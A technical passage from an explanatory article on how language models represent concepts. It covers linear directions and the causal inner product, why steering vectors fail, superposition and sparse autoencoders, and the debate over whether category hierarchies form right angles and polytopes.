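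In the readout test, the French–Spanish direction, computed from word pairs such as "année" and "año", separated activations from French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. The intervention test used 15 prompts that the model would complete with "king" and added increasing amounts of the gender vector to its activations. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the largest addition made "woman" the most likely word and "queen" the second. The odds of "King" over "king" barely changed, so the vector had little effect on capitalisation.

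Most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, with larger inner products within groups of related concepts such as the verb forms. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular even without whitening, so a value near zero isn't evidence that the model has learned to separate two concepts.

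The objection also weakens part of the intervention test. The model takes dot products of the final activation with the unembedding vectors, so the log-odds must change linearly as c grows, and only the slope can vary. For capitalisation, the slope is (w(King) − w(king)) · C⁻¹u(gender), which is again the causal inner product of the two concepts. If that product is near zero for almost any two directions, the stable odds are weak evidence. The alignment of the left-out pairs, which Park and colleagues compared with random pairs under the same inner product, is better evidence.

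They also compared the causal inner product with the ordinary one. In LLaMA-2, they were surprised to find that ordinary cosines reflected meaning fairly well, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the causal inner product still reflected meaning but the ordinary cosines did not.

In practice, the method is also limited to concepts that appear in pairs of single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into two tokens, so "prince" and "princess" cannot serve as a pair. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truth has no word pairs at all, and that one word pair can differ in several concepts at once. For truth, researchers work with activations instead. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of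 language models, describes a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which one linear probe separated true statements from false ones across topics and datasets.

### Why next-word prediction might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers two explanations for why language models represent concepts as directions, even though the training objective has no term for directions. Both explanations apply within a simplified model of text, in which each concept is a hidden variable with two possible values. A context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Each token reveals the value of every concept.

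Their first explanation concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that in all of them the model gives the same log-odds r for "queen" over "king" as for "woman" over "man". Then

(w(queen) − w(king)) · h = (w(woman) − w(man)) · h = r

for every such activation h. Subtracting one side from the other shows that the two offsets can differ only in directions that none of these activations use. Apart from those directions, the offsets are equal. The assumption holds if gender is statistically independent of every other concept. In real text it isn't, and Jiang and colleagues concede that the condition is stringent.

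The second explanation applies when the context settles the person's gender, and it does not assume independence. If the context makes clear that the person is a woman, the model should give "king" a probability of zero. A softmax probability only approaches zero as the gap between logits grows, so training keeps lengthening the offset between "king" and "queen". Earlier mathematical work showed that gradient descent on this kind of loss turns such a vector towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context, here male and female, by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the word pair, so all the gender offsets end up parallel.

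The proof isolates this one part of the training problem, uses two contexts that fix only gender, and holds their activations constant. A further theorem lets the activations change too, and shows that if all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the offsets between contexts become parallel to the offsets between words. The steering vector and the readout vector then point in the same direction in ordinary geometry. This might explain why ordinary cosines worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, but it doesn't explain the results in Gemma.

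In simulations with random dependencies among three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00 among the offsets for the same concept. This suggests that concepts don't have to be independent for a concept's offsets to align. They also compared LLaMA-2's activations for the same sentences in two languages. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with related language directions from the vocabulary than with unrelated concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

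Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reach a more general formula. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be all the possible combinations of concept values, such as "female, French, singular", and let x be the context. Then the final activation is approximately

h ≈ M [log P(c₁ | x), log P(c₂ | x), …] + m

for a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector m. In words, the activation is a linear function of the log-probabilities that the context gives to each combination. Two contexts that differ in one concept have activations that differ by M times the change in those log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues use this to treat offsets, probes and steering vectors as consequences of the same matrix. Their concepts can have more than two values and can depend on one another in any way.

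The result assumes that the model has learned the true probability of every next token. It also needs *d* + 1 tokens whose differences span the space, which is easy to satisfy, and a context and next token that together nearly determine the concepts. If they don't determine the concepts exactly, switching between the chosen tokens must also change the concepts' probabilities only slightly, both when the context is known and when it isn't. Liu and colleagues consider this natural because a concept can produce many different tokens. But "king" and "queen" each determine gender completely. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, every token determines every concept, so the two proofs make almost opposite assumptions about how much a single token reveals.

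*Beyond the Black Box* describes a third result, an "all-or-none" theorem. Under specific conditions, if several models produce the same output distribution, a linear property holds in all of them or in none. This fits the two-dimensional example, where the change of coordinates destroyed a right angle but would have kept parallel offsets parallel.

The proofs of Jiang and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues concern only the final activation, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues cite work on persuasion, truthfulness and similar traits in a 28-layer model, where probes and steering worked best at layer 15. They regard the mismatch as an open problem. It also means that the theorems don't justify steering at layer 15.

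How often words occur together may also affect whether a model represents the relation between them linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Merullo and colleagues examined relations such as the one between a country and its capital. A linear map from the activation of the first item to that of the second worked when the pairs occurred together often in the training data, but failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models learn both relations well, so a model can know a fact without storing the relation in linear form. The finding is a correlation, so it is unclear whether frequency causes the linear structure.

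### When steering along a direction fails

The intervention claim is the hardest of the three to satisfy, and steering vectors often fail to satisfy it. They tend to work on average but have little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Strong steering also makes the generated text worse.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for geometric signs that predict these failures. He used the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 36 datasets of questions, each about one behaviour or personality trait. Each question has two possible answers, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The steering vector v is the usual difference of means, which here equals the average difference between the two answers' activations over all the training questions.

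Braun found that high cosine similarity between the individual differences and v is one predictor of reliable steering. If gender were a single direction, changing "he" to "she" would move every activation in the same direction, and the cosines would be close to one. If the differences point in many directions, v is an average that describes few of them, and adding it pushes many activations somewhere they would not otherwise go.

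The other predictor is how well v separates the two groups. Researchers can measure this by projecting all the activations onto the line through the two means and comparing the gap between the groups with the spread within them. Traits whose groups overlapped less on this line were easier to steer. Both measures use only the activations, so researchers can check them before steering.

Braun also built vectors for the same traits from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, which counts against the idea that each trait has one true direction that every good method should find. Traits that were hard to steer with one type of prompt tended to be hard with the others, which suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from how the model represents the trait.

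Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. His results fit this explanation, but they don't establish that the representation is curved. Low agreement could also mean that a trait occupies a flat subspace of several dimensions, or that the paired answers differ in more than the trait. The word-specific displacements that Hu and colleagues measured would also lower agreement.

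Steering studies are also hard to compare because the coefficient that multiplies the vector has no standard unit. Yao and colleagues point out that one common method rescales its vectors to the same length for every behaviour, while another does not. A coefficient of 2 therefore produces pushes of different sizes in the two methods, and a behaviour that looks hard to steer may only have received a smaller push.

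### What to expect if concepts are directions

If gender is a direction, a probe trained on "king" and "queen" should also work on pairs that were not in its training data, such as "actor" and "actress". We would have no reason to expect this if concepts were points. Transfer to new pairs or topics is therefore a better test of the direction view than accuracy on fresh examples of the same kind. The results on left-out word pairs in LLaMA-2 and the truth probe that worked across topics both support that view.

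Directions also put no upper limit on how strongly an activation can represent a concept, whereas an activation can overshoot a point. A probe for one concept picks up no interference from another if the probe is perpendicular to the other concept's steering vector. Work on superposition studies how many concepts can share a space before some interference becomes unavoidable.

We can predict very little about clustering from directions alone, because directions do not require gaps between points. A concept with only two values, such as singular and plural, may produce two groups, and several such concepts together would produce a grid. The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" would form a parallelogram, which a clustering algorithm would split by gender or by language, depending on which offset is longer. In the worked example, the change of coordinates keeps the offsets parallel but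 changes which words are nearest neighbours. The distance between "queen" and "roi" falls from 1.41 to 1.00, while the distance between "king" and "reine" grows from 1.41 to 2.24.

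## Many directions in one space: superposition and interference

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. *Superposition* is the idea that a model fits them in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Every reading of a concept then contains some interference from the others, so the idea is plausible only if this interference stays small.

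### How large the error is

Suppose a model stores n features. Feature j has a direction uⱼ of length one and a strength aⱼ, which is zero whenever the feature is absent. The activation is their sum:

h = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Taking the dot product with uᵢ extends the earlier two-concept formula to any number of features:

uᵢ · h = aᵢ + Σ aⱼ (uⱼ · uᵢ), summed over all j other than i

This sum is the interference. Absent features add nothing to it, so the size of the error depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model stores.

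If the directions are random, each overlap uⱼ · uᵢ averages zero and has variance 1/*d*. With k other features active at strength 1, the variances add up to k/*d*. For 64 active features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, so the error has a standard deviation of 0.125. A threshold of 0.5 is then four standard deviations from both 0 and 1, and an absent feature crosses it about three times in 100,000. A model with 100,000 stored features would get about three false alarms per activation.

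This works only because the features are *sparse*, meaning few are active at once. With 1,000 active features, the standard deviation rises to 0.49, and about 16% of the absent features cross the threshold.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, write the variance more generally as the number of active features times their mean squared strength times the mean squared overlap. For n equally long vectors, the mean squared overlap can't be lower than (n − *d*)/(*d*(n − 1)). With 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 4% below the value for random directions. A model can therefore gain little by lowering the mean squared overlap, though it could still place the larger overlaps between features that rarely occur together.

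A nonlinear function can remove much of the remaining error. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron computes ReLU(uᵢ · h − 0.5), a reading of 0.1 caused by interference alone becomes 0. A reading of 1.1 becomes 0.6, which later weights can scale back up. The neuron doesn't correct the error in readings of features that are present, and it still lets through interference above 0.5 when a feature is absent.

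### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to do this. Their input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and the entries of WᵀW measure how much these directions overlap. Training minimizes the squared error between x̂ and x, with some features weighted more heavily than others.

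The simplest example in *Toy Models of Superposition* is a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

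The opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. When one feature in a pair is active at strength 1, the other gets a value of −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The pair fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. This happens in 4% of inputs if the features are independent and each is active 20% of the time. The dense network did not use pairs because its features were always active, so they would have cancelled on every input.

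In a pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, but removing the positive ones also requires a negative bias. If the squared length of each vector is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a single feature at strength 1 reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours read 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. These values also make weaker features read too low, so a single feature at strength 0.5 reads about 0.28.

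Elhage and colleagues found that a small change in sparsity or importance can abruptly switch a feature from having its own dimension to sharing one. They call this a phase change. Larger networks also formed triangles, which hold three features in two dimensions, and tetrahedra, which hold four in three. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which reuses the model, reports regular polygons for certain combinations of feature count and dimension.

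The features in these experiments were random numbers with no meaning, so the shapes came from packing alone. A regular polygon in a real model would not, then, show that the concepts at its corners are related. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that earlier work often treated as one. The first is that the activation is a sum of feature directions, and the second is that a dot product with a probe vector can recover each feature's strength. They assume that the sum is exact, at most k of the n features are active, and strengths lie between −1 and 1. They calculate how many dimensions are needed to keep the error in every reading within ε for every possible combination of active features.

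If any method of reading is allowed, a classical result from compressed sensing says that about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough. The method looks for the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation, which no single dot product can do. For linear readings, Garg and colleagues prove that

- about k² log n dimensions are enough, and
- at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary,

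up to constants that depend on ε. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The limit on k is much tighter, since doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear reading requires.

The first result follows from the interference formula. If every overlap is smaller than ε/k, k of them cannot add up to more than ε, and random directions meet this condition once there are enough dimensions. The second result uses an n × n table of the overlaps between probes and feature directions. This table has rank at most *d*, but a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere needs a high rank. Garg and colleagues show that if *d* is too small, some probe must have overlaps larger than ε/k with at least 2k features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those k features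 together pushes the error above ε.

These guarantees require far more dimensions than the earlier calculation. For a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, the constants from the proof guarantee accurate readings in 4,096 dimensions for only four active features, and 64 active features would need about 930,000 dimensions. The guarantee requires so many because it covers the worst case, in which all 64 errors have the same sign. Typical errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of k.

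Training mostly minimizes average error, so the worst case may matter less in practice. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of dimensions. In small networks, some features had vectors of ordinary length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features were statistically identical. Above a critical number of dimensions, every feature had a vector of non-negligible length. That number grew roughly as k log(n/k), as in compressed sensing, although the network had only one ReLU for decoding. A calculation that treated the vectors as nearly random predicted the loss well, which suggests that the vectors form neat polygons only in networks with few dimensions.

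When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first and with longer vectors. A model with too few dimensions may therefore have no direction at all for a rare concept, and a failed probe for that concept would not be evidence against the general claim that models represent concepts as directions.

The worst-case result still holds with a ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias to a linear reading and applying an increasing function leaves the growth rate essentially the same. Such a function can set small false readings to zero, but it never reverses the order of two readings, so a false reading that exceeds a true one will not fall below it.

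Their theorems also cover only storage. A layer with a few thousand neurons can apply only a few thousand probes, so it cannot read out a million features one by one. Interference also affects attempts to trace how features influence one another through the weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, calls this a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general and not just on single examples.

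### Overlapping directions can still give clean readings

The formula above uses each feature's own direction as its probe, but the probe can be a different vector, as with the readout and steering vectors for gender. If bᵢ is the probe for feature i, the interference from feature j is aⱼ (bᵢ · uⱼ). This is zero when bᵢ is perpendicular to uⱼ, even if the two feature directions are far from perpendicular to each other.

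For example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. The probe (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.67) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy", so neither feature interferes with the other's probe. However, both probes have a length of 1.67, so they amplify any other noise in the activation.

Garg and colleagues extend this to many features. They add one shared vector to all the feature directions and a different shared vector to all the probes. The feature directions can then be almost parallel, and so can the probes, while every reading stays accurate. But if all the vectors must have length one and the allowed error is close to zero, the features have to be nearly perpendicular. So we can't infer high interference from a high cosine between two feature directions unless we also know which probes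 the model uses.

### Recovering the directions with sparse autoencoders

The toy models have known features, but in a language model researchers have to find them. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that they train on a large number of activations. It computes

f = σ(Wₑ(h − c) + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + c

where c and bₑ are learned biases and σ is a function such as ReLU that sets many entries to zero. The list f is much longer than h. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of f active, either by penalizing active entries or by allowing only a fixed number. Researchers call the entries of f *latents*, to distinguish them from the features that the model itself may use. The columns of W_d are the estimated directions and the rows of Wₑ are the probes.

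An SAE is built on the assumption that activations are sums of directions, so it will return a list of directions whether or not the model works that way. For instance, it might split a concept that lies on a curve into several separate latents. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis, and researchers have looked instead at whether the latents are stable.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same data from different random starting points, could find very different features. A broad latent in a small SAE may also split into several narrow ones in a larger SAE.

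Part of the problem is mathematical, because replacing the directions W with WB and the strengths x with B⁻¹x leaves the sum unchanged for any invertible matrix B. Sparsity excludes most of these alternatives because they would make many more strengths non-zero, but Yao and colleagues note that it generally doesn't exclude all of them. Unstable latents could therefore mean that the model has no fixed set of directions, or that it has one and the SAE has missed it.

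### Evidence that some directions are stable

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue for the second explanation. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most k features from a fixed set, and that the data cover the combinations of those features thoroughly. Under these assumptions, they prove that the set is close to unique. A smaller set that still reproduces every activation must use at least twice as many features at once for some inputs.

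They give the example of someone who often sees a tree by a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree with no sidewalk. That takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

According to a second theorem, if SAEs too small to hold every feature allow a suitable number of active latents, they should recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. In a space of more than 3,000 dimensions, two random directions would almost never be that close.

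SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%. The overlap between SAE directions therefore doesn't come only from similarities between the datasets.

The theory also predicts that a broad latent that disappears through splitting should return in a large enough SAE. This happened with a latent for words starting with "a", whose best match got worse as the SAEs grew and then improved. The match no longer got worse when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so much of the splitting may come from forcing the latents to be too sparse.

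These results make it harder to dismiss all SAE directions as accidents of training. But they come from embedding models, not from the middle layers of models that write text. The matches also show only that SAEs agree with one another, not that the model uses the same directions.

### A yellow shovel

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether latents add up as the hypothesis suggests. If "shovel" activates one set of latents and "yellow" another, "yellow shovel" should activate roughly both, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

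They first checked this on synthetic activations made by adding known directions, and found that a wide enough SAE did behave this way. Then they compared the latents on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those in versions that added one to five adjectives. They used 200 nouns with matching adjectives and eight language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents were no longer active after adjectives were added. This share increased with the number of adjectives and often with depth.

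Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute when an adjective switches off some of a noun's latents, but does not explain the effect. The directions for "yellow" could push the reading of a "shovel" latent below its threshold. They simulated this by adding random mixtures of SAE directions to the activation of the bare noun. In some layers, this switched off about as many latents as the real adjectives did. But in the Gemma models, the simulated losses occurred mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the real losses tended to grow with depth. The simulated losses also differed much more between models than the real ones.

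Another possible explanation is *absorption*, in which a specific latent such as "yellow tool" activates in place of a general one such as "tool". SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses, so absorption is probably not the main cause either. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had computed some of the information and then represented it differently.

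Some of the lost latents may also have tracked something that did change, such as whether the noun comes directly after "a", which it does in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel". This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually caused the largest drop, but the experiment can't distinguish such latents from ones that represent the shovel itself.

The two sets of results are compatible. Peng and colleagues compared the directions in different dictionaries, while Bolik and colleagues compared which latents of one dictionary were active in different contexts. A model could have a stable set of directions and still use different ones to represent "shovel" when it follows "yellow".

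### Which observations would count against directions

Interference alone does not count against a directional code, because superposition predicts it. The code makes a stricter claim, which is that the effects of different features add up. Let h(dog, Wednesday) be the activation for a sentence that mentions both concepts. If each concept contributes a fixed vector, then

h(dog, Wednesday) − h(dog) = h(Wednesday) − h(neither)

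Mentioning Wednesday should therefore change the reading of "dog" by the same amount whether or not a dog is present. Two interfering concepts should cause an error equal to the sum of their separate errors, and doubling a concept's strength should double the error it causes. It would be evidence against the code if these predictions consistently failed, for instance if the error from "Wednesday" depended strongly on which animal the sentence mentioned.

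To test this, a researcher has to change the text rather than add a vector to an activation. Dot products are additive, so a linear probe at the layer where the vector was added will show additive errors whatever the model does. The measurement also has to come before the next nonlinear step. After a ReLU, even a directional code can show no effect up to some strength and a sudden effect beyond it, much as if the activation had crossed the boundary of a region.

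The lost latents in "yellow shovel" look like a failure of additivity, and so do the word-specific shifts that Hu and colleagues measured. But the model may also have a separate feature for yellow shovels, and with enough such features any set of activations can be described as additive. A fair test therefore has to fix the list of features in advance and count how many more are needed to describe new combinations. If a directional code needed a separate vector for most pairs of an animal and a day, it would have no advantage over giving each pair its own point.

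## Categories and hierarchies as polytopes

Researchers can compute a direction for gender from pairs such as "king" and "queen", which differ in little else, but the concept "is an animal" has no such pairs. The non-animal counterpart to "dog" could be a chair, a country or the act of running, and the offset from "dog" to "chair" also includes every other difference between dogs and chairs. Unlike gender, "animal" is also part of a hierarchy, because any word that names a mammal also names an animal.

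In 2024, Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch extended the theory of directions to categories and hierarchies. In their account, a feature such as "is an animal" has a vector with a definite length, and a category is a polytope whose corners are the vectors of its members. Two later proposals use flat-sided shapes for other purposes, one to represent sets of attributes and the other to describe the output of attention.

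### A vector with a length

Suppose v(animal) is the steering vector for "is an animal". Adding it should make an animal word more likely to come next and leave separable concepts such as language unchanged. Park and colleagues also require that it not change the odds between kinds of animal. A vector that also made "dog" more likely relative to "eagle" would mix "animal" with "mammal".

They use whitened unembedding vectors, so that the ordinary dot product serves as the causal inner product. Let g(y) be the whitened vector of the word y. Adding v(animal) to an activation changes the log-odds of "dog" over "eagle" by

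v(animal) · (g(dog) − g(eagle))

which must be zero. The same holds for every other pair of animals and, by the same argument, for every pair of non-animals, such as "chair" and "France". For an animal and a non-animal, the change must be positive. The dot product with v(animal) can therefore take only two values, one for all animal words and a lower one for all other words. Moving the origin makes the lower value zero. Park and colleagues then choose the length of v(animal) so that

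v(animal) · g(y) = ‖v(animal)‖² if y is an animal word, and 0 otherwise

All the animal words then lie on one flat sheet, and the vector runs from the origin to meet that sheet at a right angle.

A two-dimensional example, in which every animal is either a mammal or a bird, satisfies all these conditions:

| Word | Position | Dot product with v(animal) = (1, 0) | With v(mammal) = (1, 1) | With v(bird) = (1, −1) |
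|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| eagle | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| chair | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding v(animal) to an activation raises the logits of "dog" and "eagle" by 1 each and doesn't change the logit of "chair". Adding v(mammal) raises only the logit of "dog".

In the exact version of the theory, a cat is just as much an animal as a dog, and a penguin just as much a bird as a robin, so the theory can't account for the typicality effects that motivated prototype theory. Park and colleagues don't expect training to find such exact vectors. They expect the dot products of animal words to vary a little around a common value and to be far from those of all other words.

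### Why a hierarchy produces right angles

The main theorem is that v(animal) is perpendicular to v(mammal) − v(animal). The dot product of this difference with a word's vector is ‖v(mammal)‖² − ‖v(animal)‖² for mammals, −‖v(animal)‖² for other animals and zero for all other words. The difference therefore separates only mammals from other animals, which makes it the vector for the contrast between "other animal" and "mammal". Steering with v(animal) must leave that contrast unchanged, so the two vectors are perpendicular under the causal inner product. In the example, v(animal) is (1, 0) and the difference is (0, 1).

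Similar arguments show that v(animal) is perpendicular to v(bird) − v(mammal), and that the step from "mammal" to "dog" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". The vector for "dog" is then a sum of perpendicular steps, one for each level of the hierarchy:

v(dog) = v(animal) + [v(mammal) − v(animal)] + [v(dog) − v(mammal)]

By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the steps add up, so narrower concepts have longer vectors. This provides the asymmetry that single points lack. The projection of v(mammal) onto v(animal) covers the whole of v(animal), because every mammal is an animal, but the projection of v(animal) onto v(mammal) covers only part of v(mammal), which is half in the example. (Ma and Wolfinger read the hierarchy from the weights of power-diagram cells instead.)

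The same structure creates a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the example, the cosine between v(animal) and v(mammal) is 0.71, so an SAE with one latent for each concept would have to separate directions that overlap heavily. Park and colleagues suggest that a dictionary of steps, such as v(animal) and v(mammal) − v(animal), would be as easy to interpret and easier to separate.

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes the *convex hull* of its members' vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them. In the example, the hull of {mammal, bird} is the segment from (1, 1) to (1, −1), which is perpendicular to v(animal). A second theorem states that the vectors of k members form a simplex (a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can give the members any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on one line, no move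 along it could make "fish" more likely without changing the odds between "mammal" and "bird", whereas a triangle allows such a move.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, counting plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

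They estimated each category's vector from 80% of its words, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis. The method finds a direction along which the words have a high average and little spread, and sets the vector's length to that average. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, far more than most of these categories have words, so only the other 20% provided a real test. Their average projection onto the vector, divided by its length, was close to 1 for most categories, as the theory predicts, while random words averaged near zero.

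The cosines between category vectors followed the WordNet hierarchy closely enough that its outline was visible in the heatmap. The step from a parent to a child was also nearly perpendicular to the step from the grandparent to the parent. Park and colleagues also reported results for LLaMA-3 in the version they presented at ICLR in 2025. These results concern the output layer, because the whitening step uses the unembedding vectors. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the inner layers as an open question.

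### The same shapes from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles and the polytopes also appear where they should mean nothing. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code with the original settings on three kinds of altered input:

- emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness
- five nonsense categories, each with around 100 unrelated objects
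- the real animal categories, but with random numbers in place of the trained unembedding vectors

The nonsense categories gave the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also gave them with the untrained vectors, which cannot contain any information about animals.

This is partly because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Whitening strengthens the effect by spreading the word vectors as evenly as possible. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make every pair of token vectors perpendicular, or very nearly so after subtracting the mean. Gemma-2B has far more tokens (about 256,000) than dimensions, so whitening can only approximate this.

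A small example shows why perpendicular word vectors are enough to produce the hierarchy theorem. Take six words, "dog", "sandwich", "running", "France", "scientist" and "diamond", and suppose their vectors are perpendicular and have length one. Call all six the parent category and the first three the child category. The length rule then makes each category's vector the average of its words' vectors, which gives

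v(parent) · v(child) = 1/6

v(parent) · v(parent) = 1/6

so v(parent) is exactly perpendicular to v(child) − v(parent). The result would be the same for any other child list drawn from the six words. The right angle comes entirely from one list's being part of the other.

The polytopes are even easier to obtain, because any set of vectors has a convex hull, including the vectors for {dog, sandwich, running}. The simplices are no more informative, since a handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly form one. Golechha and colleagues also cite a theorem by which, in 2,048 dimensions, it takes more than 10³⁰⁰ random points before a new one is likely to fall inside their hull. We should therefore expect a concept's vector to lie outside the polytope of an unrelated category.

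### Which controls survive the critique

In a reply to the critique, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and described several new ones. Golechha and colleagues had also objected that joy and sadness came out perpendicular although they are opposites, but Park replied that their plot never used a vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors from their word lists, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between v(sadness) and v(sadness) − v(joy) was 0.68. The relation that the theorem predicts between a parent category and its child does not hold here, as expected, because joy is not a kind of sadness. The theory also doesn't predict that opposites have opposite vectors. Under the theory, joy words have a reading of zero on v(sadness), like all other words outside the sadness category, and the difference between the two vectors represents the contrast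 between joy and sadness.

One of the new baselines replaced each category's real parent with a random one. The cosines between v(child) − v(parent) and v(parent) were then no longer zero, so high dimension alone does not produce the predicted right angle. But this control is weak, because we would expect a random parent to give a nonzero cosine whether or not the model represents hierarchies. If v(child) and v(parent) are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, for example, the cosine is −0.71.

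Another baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which made each category a random set of vectors but kept every child category's word list inside its parent's. The right angles remained, which confirms a central part of the critique.

Park and colleagues then estimated the parent and child vectors from separate words, so that neither training list contained the other. The right angles remained with the real vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones. Neither high dimension nor overlapping lists can explain this difference, so the critique does not apply to this control.

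In the six-word example, if the child's vector comes from three of the words and the parent's from the other three, their dot product is zero and the right angle is lost. To keep the right angle, the child's words must project onto the parent's vector as far as the words that produced it. For example, mammals that weren't used to estimate v(animal) must still have as large an "animal" component as the words that were. The test on held-out words measured nearly the same thing, and a nonsense category should fail both tests because its words have nothing in common. The surviving evidence therefore supports a shared component among the words of a real category. The right angles follow from that component and add little evidence of their own. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical geometry to which words appear together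 in text.

The evidence for the simplices is weaker. Park replied that the contribution was to define vectors with lengths, from which polytopes follow, and that the theory makes the stronger prediction that a category's words gather at its corner. He noted that the words are slightly dispersed in practice. A convincing test would compare how tightly held-out words gather at the corners for real and random categories.

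### Ordering concepts by their attributes

Park and colleagues define a category by listing its members. One can also define it by what its members have in common, which makes it possible to combine concepts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) takes this approach from Formal Concept Analysis, a mathematical theory of objects and attributes. In this theory, a concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where the objects are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that the objects share.

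Suppose there are three animals and three attributes:

| | Lays eggs | Has feathers | Hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| hen | yes | yes | no |
| eagle | yes | yes | yes |
| crocodile | yes | no | yes |

This table contains four concepts. The broadest covers all three animals, which share only "lays eggs". Below it are {hen, eagle}, which both lay eggs and have feathers, and {eagle, crocodile}, which both lay eggs and hunt. The narrowest is {eagle}, with all three attributes. Adding attributes removes objects, so the concepts form a *lattice*, an order in which any two concepts have a *meet* (the broadest concept below both) and a *join* (the narrowest concept above both). The meet of the two middle concepts is {eagle}, and their join is the broadest concept.

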